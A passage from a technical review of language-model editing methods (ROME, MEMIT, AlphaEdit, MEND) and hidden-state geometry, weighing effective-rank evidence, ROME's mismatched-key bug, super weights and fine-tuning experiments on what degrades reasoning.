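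Other tables in the paper suggest that just one direction is nearly empty in each of these layers. Ren and colleagues report a relative change rate for every direction, which is the size of an edit's effect along that direction divided by the usual size of the signal there. If many directions were nearly empty, many rates should be enormous, unless the edit happened to miss those directions. After one AlphaEdit edit, the average rate at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is 20.9, so the rates of all 4,096 directions add up to about 85,600. The largest rate is 81,100, which leaves an average of about 1.1 for the other 4,095. One direction accounts for almost the whole average in nearly every row for the three Llama-type models.

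The largest rate is also unstable. At layer 15 it is 81,100 for AlphaEdit but 1.39 million for MEMIT, although the hidden states moved by the same average distance, 2.64, under both methods. Both calculations should divide by the same singular value of the unedited model. The seventeenfold difference could mean that the two edits differ along the corresponding direction, but it could also be rounding noise.

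A single empty direction could have a mundane cause. For example, if a processing step subtracts each vector's own average from its entries, the entries always sum to zero, which leaves exactly one direction empty. This is only a guess, because Ren and colleagues don't describe such a step and the T5 outputs have no empty direction. The complete spectrum in double precision would settle the question. Until someone publishes it, the middle layers of these models are good evidence that the space is uneven, but poor evidence that it has a large, nearly empty tail.

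### Why a low intrinsic dimension is different

Ren and colleagues also cite *The Geometry of Hidden Representations of Large Transformer Models* (Valeriani et al., 2023), which reported that the intrinsic dimension of hidden states contracts strongly in the middle layers of large transformers. Ren and colleagues infer from this that the effective rank is small and the smallest singular value is near zero. That doesn't follow, because a low-dimensional surface can bend through many more directions, as a coiled wire does.

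Consider a curve in 4,096 dimensions, with coordinates

(cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, …, cos 2048t, sin 2048t)

The curve has an intrinsic dimension of 1, since only t varies. As t makes a full turn, the first two coordinates trace a circle once, the next two trace a circle twice, and so on. If t is spread evenly over the turn, every coordinate has a variance of 1/2 and no two coordinates are correlated, so all 4,096 singular values are equal and the effective rank is 4,096.

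The T5 measurements include a less extreme case from a real model. The feed-forward block of T5-3B uses a matrix and a nonlinear function to widen a vector from 1,024 entries to 16,384. Each widened vector is determined by 1,024 numbers, so the intrinsic dimension of these vectors cannot exceed 1,024. Their effective rank could not exceed 1,024 either if the block only multiplied by a matrix, but Ren and colleagues report an effective rank of 5,997 in one decoder layer. They must therefore have measured the vectors after the nonlinear function, which bends the surface into thousands of additional directions.

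This also makes the percentages for T5's widened vectors hard to interpret. An effective rank of 839 is only 5.1% of the vectors' 16,384 dimensions, but it is 82% of the 1,024 numbers from which the block computed them. The low ranks of the block outputs are more convincing evidence of collapse, since those vectors have only 1,024 entries.

The reverse inference holds. Points that lie in a flat subspace of 50 dimensions have an intrinsic dimension of at most 50. So a low effective rank limits the intrinsic dimension, provided the rank is low because the points lie in a low-dimensional subspace and not because one direction accounts for most of the variance.

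### Compression valleys

The high effective ranks in Llama's middle layers can also be reconciled with the "compression valleys" of Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues, the middle layers where a massive activation leaves one direction with nearly all of the total. The valleys appear in the residual stream, while Ren and colleagues measured the outputs of individual feed-forward blocks, which need not contain the massive activation.

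The two studies offer only limited support for each other's arguments, because a compression valley indicates one very strong direction, while the argument about parameter edits depends on there being very weak ones. Removing the massive activation restored most of the entropy, which could not have happened if the hidden states had no variation in the remaining directions.

### How the geometry develops in training

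A model's spectrum changes unevenly over the course of training. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, tracked it using checkpoints saved during training. They studied the 1- and 7-billion-parameter versions of AI2's OLMo-2, over a training run of about 4 trillion tokens, and EleutherAI's Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. At each checkpoint, they ran 15,000 web texts through the model and took the last layer's hidden state for the last token of each text.

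They call their main measure RankMe but define it with the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, assuming centred vectors. This makes it the covariance effective rank, so its values are not comparable with the original RankMe or, probably, with the figures of Ren and colleagues. Alongside this measure, they fitted a power law to the eigenvalues, λₖ ∝ k⁻ᵅ. A larger α means that variance falls off faster from one direction to the next. The example above with singular values proportional to 1/√k has an α of 1.

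The loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, fell almost steadily throughout. The effective rank went down, up and down again:

1. In the "warmup" phase, while the training program was still raising the size of its update steps, the hidden states quickly collapsed onto a few dominant directions.
2. In the "entropy-seeking" phase, the effective rank grew two- to threefold as the hidden states spread into many more directions.
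3. In the "compression-seeking" phase, variance concentrated along the strongest directions again while others contracted.

The three phases occurred in the same order in both model families and at different sizes, including Pythia models with fewer than a billion parameters. The order also held in intermediate layers and did not change with the number or length of the texts. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model may go through further rounds of expansion and compression late in training, so there may be more than three phases.

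The first phase, when the model performs worst, is the clearest case of dimensional collapse in this literature, and it is temporary. The later compression is milder and happens while the model improves, so a falling effective rank does not by itself indicate damage.

Li and colleagues relate each phase to what the Pythia models had learned by that point. They compared each model's predictions with a simple program that finds the longest stretch of preceding text that also occurs in the training data and counts what followed it there. Agreement with this program rose during the expansion and peaked near its end, which suggests the models were learning short common phrases. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved in both later phases. Accuracy on TriviaQA, which asks for facts without offering choices, rose mostly during the compression.

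Li and colleagues think that the compression phase helps a model use information from further back in the text. The timing is consistent with this, but almost everything about a model changes during training, so the timing alone doesn't show that compression is the cause. TriviaQA accuracy might rise simply because the model has by then seen more facts often enough to learn them.

Their explanation for the phases themselves is stronger, because they reproduced the phases in a small model. It has a linear map from inputs to features, a second linear map from features to a score for each class, and the same kind of loss that language models use. Training it by gradient descent gave all three phases only when some classes were much more common than others and the features had fewer dimensions than there were classes. Language models meet both conditions, since a few tokens are far more frequent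 than the rest and the vocabulary is much larger than the dimension of a hidden state. This shows that ordinary training can produce the phases without anything specific to transformers, but it doesn't show that they have the same cause in a large model.

### What post-training changes

Most edited models have been trained further after pretraining. Li and colleagues measured the effects of this training in Tülu 3.1, a set of 8-billion-parameter models that AI2 built on Llama and released at each stage. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns from pairs of answers to favour the one people preferred. Both stages increased the effective rank, and the models got better on material like their training data but less robust on other material.

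The last stage, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, lowered the effective rank instead. This stage rewards the model when a program can confirm its answer, for instance to a math problem. The model's reward rose, and its answers became less varied. Li and colleagues tested problem-solving with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. They drew 512 attempts per problem and used values of k up to 256. A model with less varied answers gains less from more attempts, even if its first attempt is more often right.

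The results for post-training come from one family of models, so they may depend on AI2's recipe. Still, they are a reason not to attribute an instruction-tuned model's spectrum to pre-training alone. The two 8-billion-parameter models that Ren and colleagues measured also differ at the last layer, where the effective rank is 34% in the DeepSeek model and 25% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layers 5 to 15, the two are almost identical. Fine-tuning could explain the difference, but checking this would require measuring the base model, which Ren and colleagues did not do.

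### What the variance represents

None of these measures shows what the variation in hidden states depends on. In *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, Abrahao (2026) separated the variance by source in 14 GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Abrahao took hidden states from the second-to-last layer on Wikipedia text and grouped them by the token that came next in the text. A clustering algorithm then sorted these tokens into ten broad categories by their average hidden states.

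The total variance is the sum of three parts. The first is the variance among hidden states with the same next token, which reflects differences in context. The second is the variance of the token averages within each category, and the third is the variance of the category averages.

| Source of variance | 13 models | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
| Context, for the same next token | 79–91% | 69% |
| Which token, within a category | 4–13% | 4% |
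| Which category | 4–12% | 28% |

So two places in a text where the next word is "river" usually have quite different hidden states. The shares hardly changed when Abrahao increased the number of distinct next tokens from about 500 to about 25,000, and they showed no consistent trend with model size. GPT-2 XL is an exception because its category averages lie nearly on one line, which is another example of a dominant direction in a working model.

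If a model's hidden states depended only on a rough category of the next word, they would cluster around a few points, and their differences would span only a few directions. The large share of variance due to context rules that out. The hidden states could still be dimensionally collapsed, though, because this share doesn't measure how many directions the variance spans. In principle, all the variation due to context could lie along one line.

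The same limit applies to Abrahao's main theorem, which proves that some spread is unavoidable. Take a category with just two words, a and b. Let q be the probability that the model gives to a rather than b for a hidden state h, and let q̄ be its average over contexts. Let I be the information that the hidden state provides about which word the model will choose, and let R be the maximum length of u, the difference between the two words' rows in the model's output matrix. The spread D of the hidden states, meaning their total variance, then satisfies

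D ≥ 16 q̄(1 − q̄) I / R²

The proof has three steps. First, I is at most Var(q)/(q̄(1 − q̄)), so a large I requires a large Var(q). Second, Var(q) is at most Var(u·h)/16, because q is the logistic function of u·h plus a constant, and the slope of that function never exceeds 1/4. Third, Var(u·h) is at most R² times the total variance D. Combining these inequalities gives the bound. For example, if both words are equally likely overall and context provides 0.5 nats of information, out of a possible 0.69, then D must be at least 2/R².

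Abrahao checked the version of the inequality for Var(u·h) on 286 pairs of words in four models, and it held for all of them. Since the inequality is a theorem about the same quantities, this mostly confirms that the calculation was right. The bound was also loose, with a median variance 21 times the required minimum.

The theorem rules out complete collapse within a category whenever the model uses context to choose between words in that category. But for any one pair of words, the required spread can lie entirely along a single direction, u. A model that distinguishes thousands of words by context seems to need many such directions, but the theorem covers only pairs, and Abrahao leaves the general version as a conjecture.

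The division of variance also changes during training. In the Pythia models, the share due to categories rose abruptly between steps 32 and 64, peaked at 15–21% within the first thousand steps, and then fell to 5–7% by the middle of training. It later rose again, by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8, in four of the six model sizes. Abrahao wrote down four predictions before repeating the analysis on OLMo-2, and three held. The early peak may be related to the warmup collapse that Li and colleagues observed, because in both, a few broad distinctions dominate the hidden states early in training. Abrahao, however, treats the peak as separate from changes in the overall spectrum.

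## Do edited models lose the ability to reason, and why?

In Ren and colleagues' account, a small edit has an outsized effect along low-variance directions, and the resulting distortion makes the model fail at reasoning. They tested this on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, after 10 edits in a row and after 100. Besides ROME, MEND and AlphaEdit, they used RECT, a variant of ROME that limits how much the weights can change.

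Five of the eight tests are sets of mathematics problems, including MATH-500 and problems from the American competitions AIME and AMC. The other three are multiple-choice: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), ARC (school science) and MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects). All scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Method and number of edits | Average of five mathematics sets | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond | ARC | MMLU-Pro |
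|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 53.47 | 83.20 | 28.79 | 87.80 | 46.13 |
| ROME, 10 | 50.73 | 82.20 | 18.69 | 85.15 | 43.30 |
| ROME, 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RECT, 10 | 45.10 | 83.60 | 20.20 | 86.26 | 44.66 |
| RECT, 100 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AlphaEdit, 10 | 53.92 | 85.20 | 25.76 | 87.97 | 45.51 |
| AlphaEdit, 100 | 53.12 | 81.40 | 24.75 | 88.05 | 45.84 |
| MEND, 10 or 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

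After ten edits, the average mathematics score fell by 2.74 points with ROME and 8.37 with RECT. After 100 edits, it was near zero with both methods, and with MEND it was near zero by the tenth edit. AlphaEdit stayed within half a point of the unedited model.

RECT's average loss of 8.37 points after ten edits may be mostly due to a misprint. Its AMC score is 33.02, the same as its AIME 2024 score, while the unedited model scores 68.67 on AMC. The drop on AMC accounts for 7.13 of the 8.37 points. On the other four mathematics sets, RECT lost 1.55 points on average and ROME lost 2.90.

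GPQA-Diamond is also weak evidence. It has 198 questions with four options each, so guessing gets about 50 right, and the unedited model got only 57. AlphaEdit's drop after 100 edits is eight questions, which could easily be chance.

Random guessing would get about a quarter of the multiple-choice questions right on GPQA-Diamond and ARC, and about a tenth on MMLU-Pro, so a model that scores zero has probably stopped producing readable answers. The results after 100 edits therefore show a general breakdown that includes reasoning. The results after ten edits are better evidence about reasoning itself, and there the losses are mostly small, except with MEND.

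### Did the edits work?

Ren and colleagues also scored the edits themselves, using facts from ZsRE, a set of short factual questions. In each cell below, the first number is for single edits and the second is for a sequence of edits.

| Method | Reliability | Generalisation | Locality | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 3 | 3 | 15.5 | 4.4 |
| ROME | 36 → 1 | 42 → 0 | 3 → 0 | 18.0 → 0 |
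| RECT | 37 → 0 | 35 → 0 | 6 → 0 | 16.0 → 0 |
| MEND | 36 → 0 | 42 → 0 | 10.5 → 0 | 15.5 → 0 |
| AlphaEdit | 43 → 46 | 24 → 35 | 13.5 → 8 | 8.9 → 7.6 |

Under the paper's definition, locality is agreement with the original model, so the unedited model should score 100. It scores 15.5 because another language model graded its answers against the dataset's reference answers, which means the score measures accuracy on questions unrelated to the edits. After a sequence of edits with AlphaEdit, the model scores 8, about half its unedited score. This is a serious loss, but much smaller than 8 out of 100 suggests.

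A second check compared each answer with the original model's answer token by token. AlphaEdit left 20.7% of the answers to unrelated questions exactly the same after single edits, and 1.3% after a sequence of edits. This check errs in the other direction, because it counts any rewording as a change. Ren and colleagues do not name the model they used for it.

AlphaEdit's reliability is also low on the DeepSeek model, at 46%, compared with 69% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In some cases the DeepSeek model's written reasoning undid the edit. One edit was supposed to make Dagobert, a Frankish king, the father of Eteocles, who in Greek myth is the son of Oedipus. The edited model began its reasoning with "Dagobert", then wrote that this was wrong and gave the father as Clovis I, another Frankish king. Ren and colleagues give only a few such cases and no count, so it is unclear how much of the low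 score they explain.

### Gradual decline and sudden failure

*Model Editing at Scale Leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli, 2024) describes two phases in long sequences of ROME and MEMIT edits. The model first loses earlier edits and other abilities slowly, then fails abruptly. Ren and colleagues saw something similar in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table lists reliability, in percent, as the number of edits grows.

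| Method | 1 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 83 | 83 | 83 | 83 | 84 | 80 | 74 |
| MEMIT | 79 | 74 | 73 | 75 | 73 | 71 | 0 |
| ROME | 80 | 73 | 43 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| MEND | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

MEMIT held nearly steady for 500 edits, but all four of its edit scores were zero by 1,000, so testing the model after the 500th edit would have given little warning of the drop.

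The number of edits at which MEMIT fails is uncertain. In a second experiment, Ren and colleagues retrieved the edited facts and put them in the prompt. Even with this help, MEMIT scored zero at 500 edits, although it had scored 71% without it in the first experiment. Either MEMIT failed after fewer edits in the second run or one of the tables contains an error.

In the same experiment, the model scored zero after 100 ROME edits even when the prompt included the retrieved facts. This suggests that the edits did more than erase facts, because a model that had only lost facts should still have been able to read the answers from the prompt.

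### When a single edit is enough

Some models break down after one edit. In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) used ROME to add to GPT-J the fact that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter, and the model's output became meaningless. They then tested each of the 21,919 invented facts in the CounterFact dataset as a separate edit, restoring the original weights each time, and counted a perplexity above 1,000 as a breakdown. ROME caused 77 breakdowns in GPT-2 XL, 85 in GPT-J and 21 in Llama-2-7B, which is fewer than 0.4% of the edits for each model.

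The worst edit for each model had these effects, with test scores in percent:

| Model | Perplexity | PIQA | HellaSwag | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 68 → 179,838 | 70.8 → 52.7 | 40.0 → 25.7 | 44.6 → 0 |
| GPT-J | 50 → 184,391 | 75.4 → 51.9 | 49.5 → 26.2 | 61.4 → 0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 37 → 7,751 | 78.5 → 50.9 | 57.1 → 26.1 | 68.1 → 0.1 |
| Random guessing | – | 50 | 25 | 0 |

PIQA tests whether a model can pick the right one of two solutions to an everyday physical problem, HellaSwag whether it can pick which of four endings fits a passage, and LAMBADA whether it can predict a passage's last word. PIQA and HellaSwag scores come from comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to fixed answers, so a broken model scores at chance level instead of zero.

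The usual locality score can miss such a breakdown. One ROME edit to GPT-2 XL changed the maker of Motion, an Apple product, to Microsoft. The edited model got a perfect locality score, but its perplexity was 6,275 and its PIQA score was close to chance. After another edit, which moved Vanderbilt University to Toronto, locality was zero while perplexity and PIQA were almost normal. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend perplexity as a quick check. Across 23 edited versions of each model, higher perplexity went with lower test scores.

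They also ran sequences of edits, using the 107 facts that had broken at least one model and 107 ordinary facts from the same dataset. After ROME edits with the ordinary facts, Llama-2-7B's perplexity rose only from 37.3 to 37.5, and its LAMBADA score fell only from 68.1% to 67.3%. After ROME edits with the other 107, its perplexity was 1.19 × 10¹¹ and its test scores were near chance. MEND and a fine-tuning method broke the model with either set.

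So a hundred ROME edits don't always ruin a model. This is hard to reconcile with the Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct results, where ROME's reliability fell to 2% after 50 edits. The two experiments used different models and different facts, so we can't tell which of these caused the results to differ.

### The mismatched keys

In a follow-up study, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, traced the single-edit failures to an inconsistency in ROME's code. ROME's update formula divides by kᵀC⁻¹k, where the subject's key k is supposed to be an average over various short texts placed before the subject. The code used this averaged key, k̄, in one place, but in another it used kᵘ, the key of the subject with nothing in front of it. It therefore divided by

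k̄ᵀC⁻¹kᵘ

When both keys are the same, this number is always positive, because C is a covariance matrix. When they differ, it can be close to zero even if neither key is small. For example, if C is the 2×2 identity matrix and k̄ is (3, 1), using k̄ twice gives 3² + 1² = 10. Replacing one k̄ with kᵘ = (−0.3, 1) gives −0.9 + 1 = 0.1, which makes the update 100 times as large.

The measured divisors follow the same pattern, averaging 0.04 in GPT-2 XL for the facts that broke the model and 9.60 for ordinary facts. The averages were 0.04 and 12.78 in GPT-J, and 0.01 and 2.63 in Llama-2-7B. The matrix that ROME divides by this number differed far less between the two groups.

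For most subjects the two keys are similar, so mixing them does little harm. But in nearly all the failures in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the subject was a single token at the start of the prompt, as in "Twitter was acquired by". The first token has no earlier tokens to draw on, and its key is unlike those of later tokens. First tokens have very similar keys whatever the word is. At the edited layer of GPT-2 XL, their average distance from their common centre was 0.58, compared with 13.9 for later tokens. Placing text before the subject moves it out of the first position, so k̄ looks like a normal later-token key, while kᵘ is still a first-token key.

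Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B did not fail on these facts, because their software adds a special marker at the start of every input, so the subject is never first. When Yang and colleagues removed the marker, these models broke down too. The facts had not changed, so this is strong evidence that the subject's position matters.

The 21 failures in Llama-2-7B instead involve subjects that end in a full stop, such as "Clint Murchison, Jr.", and Yang and colleagues do not explain them. Massive activations may be the cause, since the first full stop can have one in this model. A name's final full stop could therefore have a massive activation when the name stands alone but not when another full stop precedes it, which would make the two keys differ sharply. No experiment has confirmed this for these failures.

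The repair is to use k̄ everywhere. On the facts that had broken each model, it had this effect:

| Model | Perplexity before any edit | Worst perplexity, original code | Worst perplexity, repaired code | Edits that worked | Edits that worked with text before the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 68.8 | 26,085 | 70.7 | 5% | 100% |
| GPT-J | 49.0 | 25,909 | 51.8 | 31% | 100% |
| Llama-2-7B | 33.2 | 10,575 | 33.2 | 19% | 91% |

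Edits made with the repaired code no longer broke the models, but at first most did not take effect. This was because the edit stored the new fact under k̄, while the test prompts still began with the subject, which gave it its unusual key. Adding random text before the prompt solved this, although the models still gave the new answer for only 17–33% of reworded prompts. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli independently found the same inconsistency in *Rebuilding ROME* (2024).

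These failures come from a fault in one algorithm, so they are not evidence that language models are generally fragile. The updates were also far too large for the theory of Ren and colleagues, which assumes small changes. The fault probably explains few of the failures in their experiments, because Llama-type models normally have the marker at the start.

The repair also doesn't explain why models fail after long sequences of edits. MEMIT uses a different formula, yet editing the 107 hard facts in sequence raised Llama-2-7B's perplexity to 68,500, compared with 99.8 after the ordinary ones. Unusual keys may therefore also damage models edited with other methods.

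### Super weights

A far smaller change to the weights can also destroy a model. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu et al., 2024) reported that setting one particular weight to zero can raise perplexity about a thousandfold and reduce accuracy on standard tests to the level of guessing. The paper found such "super weights" in the down-projection matrices of early feed-forward blocks. A super weight produces a massive activation, most of which disappears when the weight is removed. Restoring the activation by hand recovered only part of the lost accuracy, so its disappearance explains only some of the damage.

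This kind of failure can raise the effective rank. A cloud with singular values 10, 1, 1 and 1 has an effective rank of 2.2. If the dominant direction's singular value shrinks to 1, the effective rank rises to 4, even though the cloud has gained no new variation and the model has lost a signal it depends on. An experiment by Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues on LLaMA3 8B showed the geometric part of this, the rise in effective rank. A higher effective rank after an edit is therefore not evidence that the model is undamaged.

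Setting a super weight to zero shows that a tiny change to a model can have enormous consequences, as Ren and colleagues claim of edits. But that damage comes through one of the strongest directions in the space, whereas Ren and colleagues' theory is about the weakest. An editing method also adds a calculated matrix, usually in a later layer, rather than setting a chosen weight to zero. Showing that ordinary edits disturb super weights or the activations they produce would take a separate experiment.

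### Weighing the possible causes

There are four main candidates for what ruins an edited model, and they predict different things.

| Cause | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Oversized update | The damage depends on the size of the weight change, whichever fact it encodes. Keeping the change small prevents it. |
| Interference between stored facts | Related facts and earlier edits suffer first. Losses build up gradually, and general abilities last longest. |
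| Distorted geometry | The damage grows with how far the model's important directions move, even if the effective rank stays the same. |
| Lost dimensions | The effective rank falls before ability does, or along with it. |

More than one may be at work, since a huge update would also distort the geometry and disturb stored facts.

An oversized update is the best explanation for the single-edit failures. The divisor separated the harmful edits from the harmless ones, and correcting it prevented the damage. The evidence is mixed for long sequences of edits. RECT limits the size of each update, yet the DeepSeek model still scored zero after 100 edits, though many limited changes can add up to a large one. A direct test would add a random matrix of the same size as the accumulated edits. If the model failed just as badly, the size of the change would be enough to explain the failure.

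Interference fits AlphaEdit's results. In the DeepSeek model, accuracy on unrelated questions fell by half while mathematics scores held steady. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, reliability fell from 84% after 200 edits to 69% after edits from the whole dataset. Interference does not explain why a model stops producing readable answers, or why it cannot use a fact given in its prompt.

The most useful data on distorted geometry come from Ren and colleagues, who compared the space spanned by the strongest 10, 200 or 2,000 principal directions at layer 30 of the DeepSeek model before and after editing. Their measure is 1 when the space has not moved. They describe it as the cosine of the smallest angle between the two spaces, but that cosine cannot fall as more directions are included, and theirs often does. It is more likely the cosine of the largest angle, in which case a value near 0 means that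 at least one direction has left the space.

| Method and number of edits | Strongest 10 | Strongest 200 | Strongest 2,000 | Mathematics average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit, 10 | 0.999 | 0.901 | 0.016 | 53.92 |
| AlphaEdit, 100 | 0.994 | 0.207 | 0.105 | 53.12 |
| ROME, 10 | 0.936 | 0.151 | 0.002 | 50.73 |
| ROME, 100 | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0 |

The model could still solve mathematics problems when the larger spaces had changed, and failed only when the ten strongest directions had also changed. The low values for 2,000 directions may mean very little, because directions with nearly equal singular values can easily swap ranks. Four measurements at one layer are weak evidence, but they suggest that ability depends more on the strong directions than on the weak ones. They don't show that the distortion caused the failure, since an oversized update could have caused both.

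The theory's central measure is the relative change rate, written R_k, which is the size of an edit's effect along a direction divided by the usual size of the signal there. It poorly predicts which methods do harm. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a single ROME edit raised R_k above 1 in at least 4,093 of 4,096 directions at every measured layer from 5 to 30. A single MEND edit did so in only 14, 1 and 1 directions at the three layers it changes. After ten edits, however, ROME still had a reliability of 73% while MEND had 0%, the opposite of what we would expect if amplification led to failure.

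The measurements may be unreliable. ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit moved the hidden states by the same average distance, to two decimal places, at every measured layer from 10 to 30. Three different updates should not match so closely, so the figures may include a difference between the runs that the edits did not cause.

In support of their account, Ren and colleagues report that, as edits accumulated, reliability tended to be lower when median R_k was higher. The rank correlations were −0.86 for ROME and −0.96 for MEMIT, but only −0.20 for AlphaEdit. Amplification and damage both tend to increase with the number of edits, so they would correlate even if neither caused the other. Ren and colleagues also correlated R_k with edit scores rather than with results on reasoning tests.

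Of the four explanations, the loss of dimensions has the least support. Ren and colleagues measured effective rank only before editing, so their experiments cannot show whether a model loses dimensions as it fails. A convincing test would measure effective rank and test scores after each edit. It would also measure the massive activations separately, because losing one dominant direction could raise the effective rank and hide the loss of many weaker ones.

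## Does a lower effective dimension itself impair reasoning?

In principle, a model can have too few dimensions to work well. It computes its scores for the next token by multiplying the last hidden state h by an output matrix E. If all its last hidden states lay on one line, each would be h = h₀ + t·u, where only the number t depends on the text. The scores would then be Eh₀ + t·Eu, so the text could affect the prediction only through t. With r directions, the text could affect it through r numbers. This argument sets a limit, but it doesn't establish how many directions a reasoning task needs, and working models have hundreds.

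Arithmetic provides some evidence that the limit matters in practice. In *Seq-VCR*, Arefin and colleagues (2025) argue that collapse in the intermediate layers limits a transformer's ability to carry out several operations in sequence. To spread the hidden states over more directions, they add a penalty to the training loss that grows when a coordinate varies too little across examples or when different coordinates are correlated. A model trained this way got 99.5% of the products exactly right when multiplying two five-digit numbers, while an ordinary model of the same size got 0%.

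The successful model also had pause tokens, which are meaningless tokens between the question and the answer that give a model more positions for computation, so the 99.5% is the result of two changes. A fair test of the penalty compares models trained with and without it that both have pause tokens. Even a clear gain in that test could come from something other than the extra dimensions, because a penalty alters every step of training. Still, this is better evidence than a correlation between rank and accuracy, because the penalty acts directly on the spread of the hidden states.

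### Fewer directions, better scores

Fine-tuning can also reduce the number of directions while improving a model. Solgi, Tian and Zhang (2026), in *LoRi*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on KodCode, a set of programming problems, using solutions that begin with written reasoning. They combined the hidden states from every layer and reasoning token into one matrix and counted the directions needed to reach 95% and 99% of its energy. MBPP and HumanEval are two other programming tests, and all scores are percentages.

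| Llama-3.2-1B | Directions for 95% | Directions for 99% | Energy outside the strongest 64 | KodCode | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 293 | 615 | 27.6% | 15.5 | 35.5 | 21.3 |
| After fine-tuning | 85 | 206 | 7.7% | 32.5 | 37.0 | 35.4 |

The 95% count fell by 71%, and no score got worse. Solgi and colleagues take this as a sign of more structured hidden states rather than collapse. But the count depends mostly on the strongest directions, so it could fall because those grew while the weak ones stayed the same.

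There is also no sign that the concentration caused the improvement. When Solgi and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on KodCode without the reasoning text, it scored 41.2%, compared with 32.5% with the reasoning. They did not publish a spectrum for the model trained without reasoning, so we can't tell whether it became concentrated too. The improvement in the concentrated model is useful mainly as a counterexample to the idea that fewer directions always mean less ability.

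Their main experiment tests how much of a model's reasoning lies in its strongest directions. A teacher model writes out its reasoning, and a student has to answer after five internal steps that produce no text. Training pushes the mean and covariance of the student's hidden states towards the teacher's, but only along the 256 strongest directions of the teacher's hidden states. On three sets of school mathematics problems, a student based on Llama-3.1-8B averaged 62.9%, compared with 64.0% for a model that wrote out its reasoning and 34.9% for one trained to answer immediately.

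So 256 of 4,096 directions carry enough of the teacher's signal to train a good student. The student may still reason in more than 256 dimensions, because the training signal leaves out the other 3,840 directions without forcing them to zero.

*The Truth is in There* (Sharma, Ash and Misra, 2023) introduced LASER, which removes directions from the weights instead. It replaces a chosen weight matrix with a low-rank approximation by dropping the smallest singular components. This sometimes made the model more accurate without retraining. The gains depended on which matrix they cut and how far, so the result doesn't show that removal helps in general. Cutting can also go too far, as it did in Andriianov and colleagues' models when it went below the effective rank.

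Reducing the rank of a weight matrix also does not necessarily reduce the effective dimension of the hidden states. If a feed-forward block's output matrix has rank 100, the block can only add vectors that lie in a 100-dimensional subspace. But the residual stream also contains what every other block has added, so it may still vary in all its directions.

### More directions, a worse model

Wang found the opposite pattern, in which hidden states spread out as a model got worse. Wang fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B for 1,000 steps on Dolly, a collection of about 15,000 instructions with answers, and ran each condition with three random seeds. In one condition, training cycled through only eight examples. In another, the learning rate was fifteen times normal, with no warm-up. A third used only one type of question.

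Wang measured the loss on 256 Dolly texts that were in none of the training sets. For the same texts, Wang scaled the last layer's hidden states to equal length and computed their spectrum. The perplexities in the table are calculated from the average losses.

| Fine-tuning condition | Held-out loss | Perplexity | Covariance effective rank | Centred RankMe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.53 | 13 | 175 | 813 |
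| Eight repeated examples | 4.43 | 84 | 329 | 878 |
| Learning rate × 15 | 3.15 | 23 | 183 | below 813 |
| One type of question | 2.59 | 13 | 179 | 816 |

Training on eight repeated examples raised the loss by 75% relative to ordinary fine-tuning and nearly doubled the covariance effective rank. Both rank measures rose in all three repetitions, by more than ten times the pooled standard deviation between seeds. Choosing the model with the highest rank would therefore have selected the worst of the four. Ordinary fine-tuning left the covariance effective rank slightly below the 192 that Wang measured before fine-tuning.

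The rise came from variance shifting towards weaker directions. In the runs with repeated examples, total variance grew from 650 to 820 while the variance along the strongest direction fell from 85 to 75, so that direction's share dropped from 13% to 9%. Because Wang scaled every vector to a squared length of 1,024, the average cosine similarity between two vectors is 1 − T/1,024, where T is the total variance. This average therefore fell from about 0.37 to 0.20, so the vectors pointed in more varied directions.

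Wang reports this shift but not its cause. A model that has memorised eight examples may respond erratically to unfamiliar text, which would add variation that carries no useful information. If so, the extra directions would be a by-product of the damage. Testing this would require measuring what the new variation depends on.

The high learning rate, however, lowered centred RankMe by 3.6 pooled standard deviations, so two kinds of damage to one model moved centred RankMe in opposite directions. The covariance effective rank rose, but by an amount within the noise.

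### The same rise in rank with opposite results

A second experiment compared the conditions more closely. For each seed, Wang trained a model normally for 300 steps, then continued from that checkpoint in four ways for another 600 steps. The one new condition was training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with worked solutions, at eight times the normal learning rate. At the branching point, the loss was 2.58 on Dolly and 1.40 on GSM8K's test problems. The table gives the changes and final losses over three seeds; the rank changes for ordinary fine-tuning are approximate.

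| Continued training | Change in RankMe | Change in centred RankMe | Dolly loss | GSM8K loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | about +2 | about −1 | 2.53 to 2.55 | 1.38 to 1.39 |
| Eight repeated examples | +96 to +109 | +65 to +74 | 3.95 to 4.60 | 2.42 to 3.00 |
| Learning rate × 15 | −2 to +14 | −16 to −5 | 3.14 to 3.33 | 2.22 to 2.30 |
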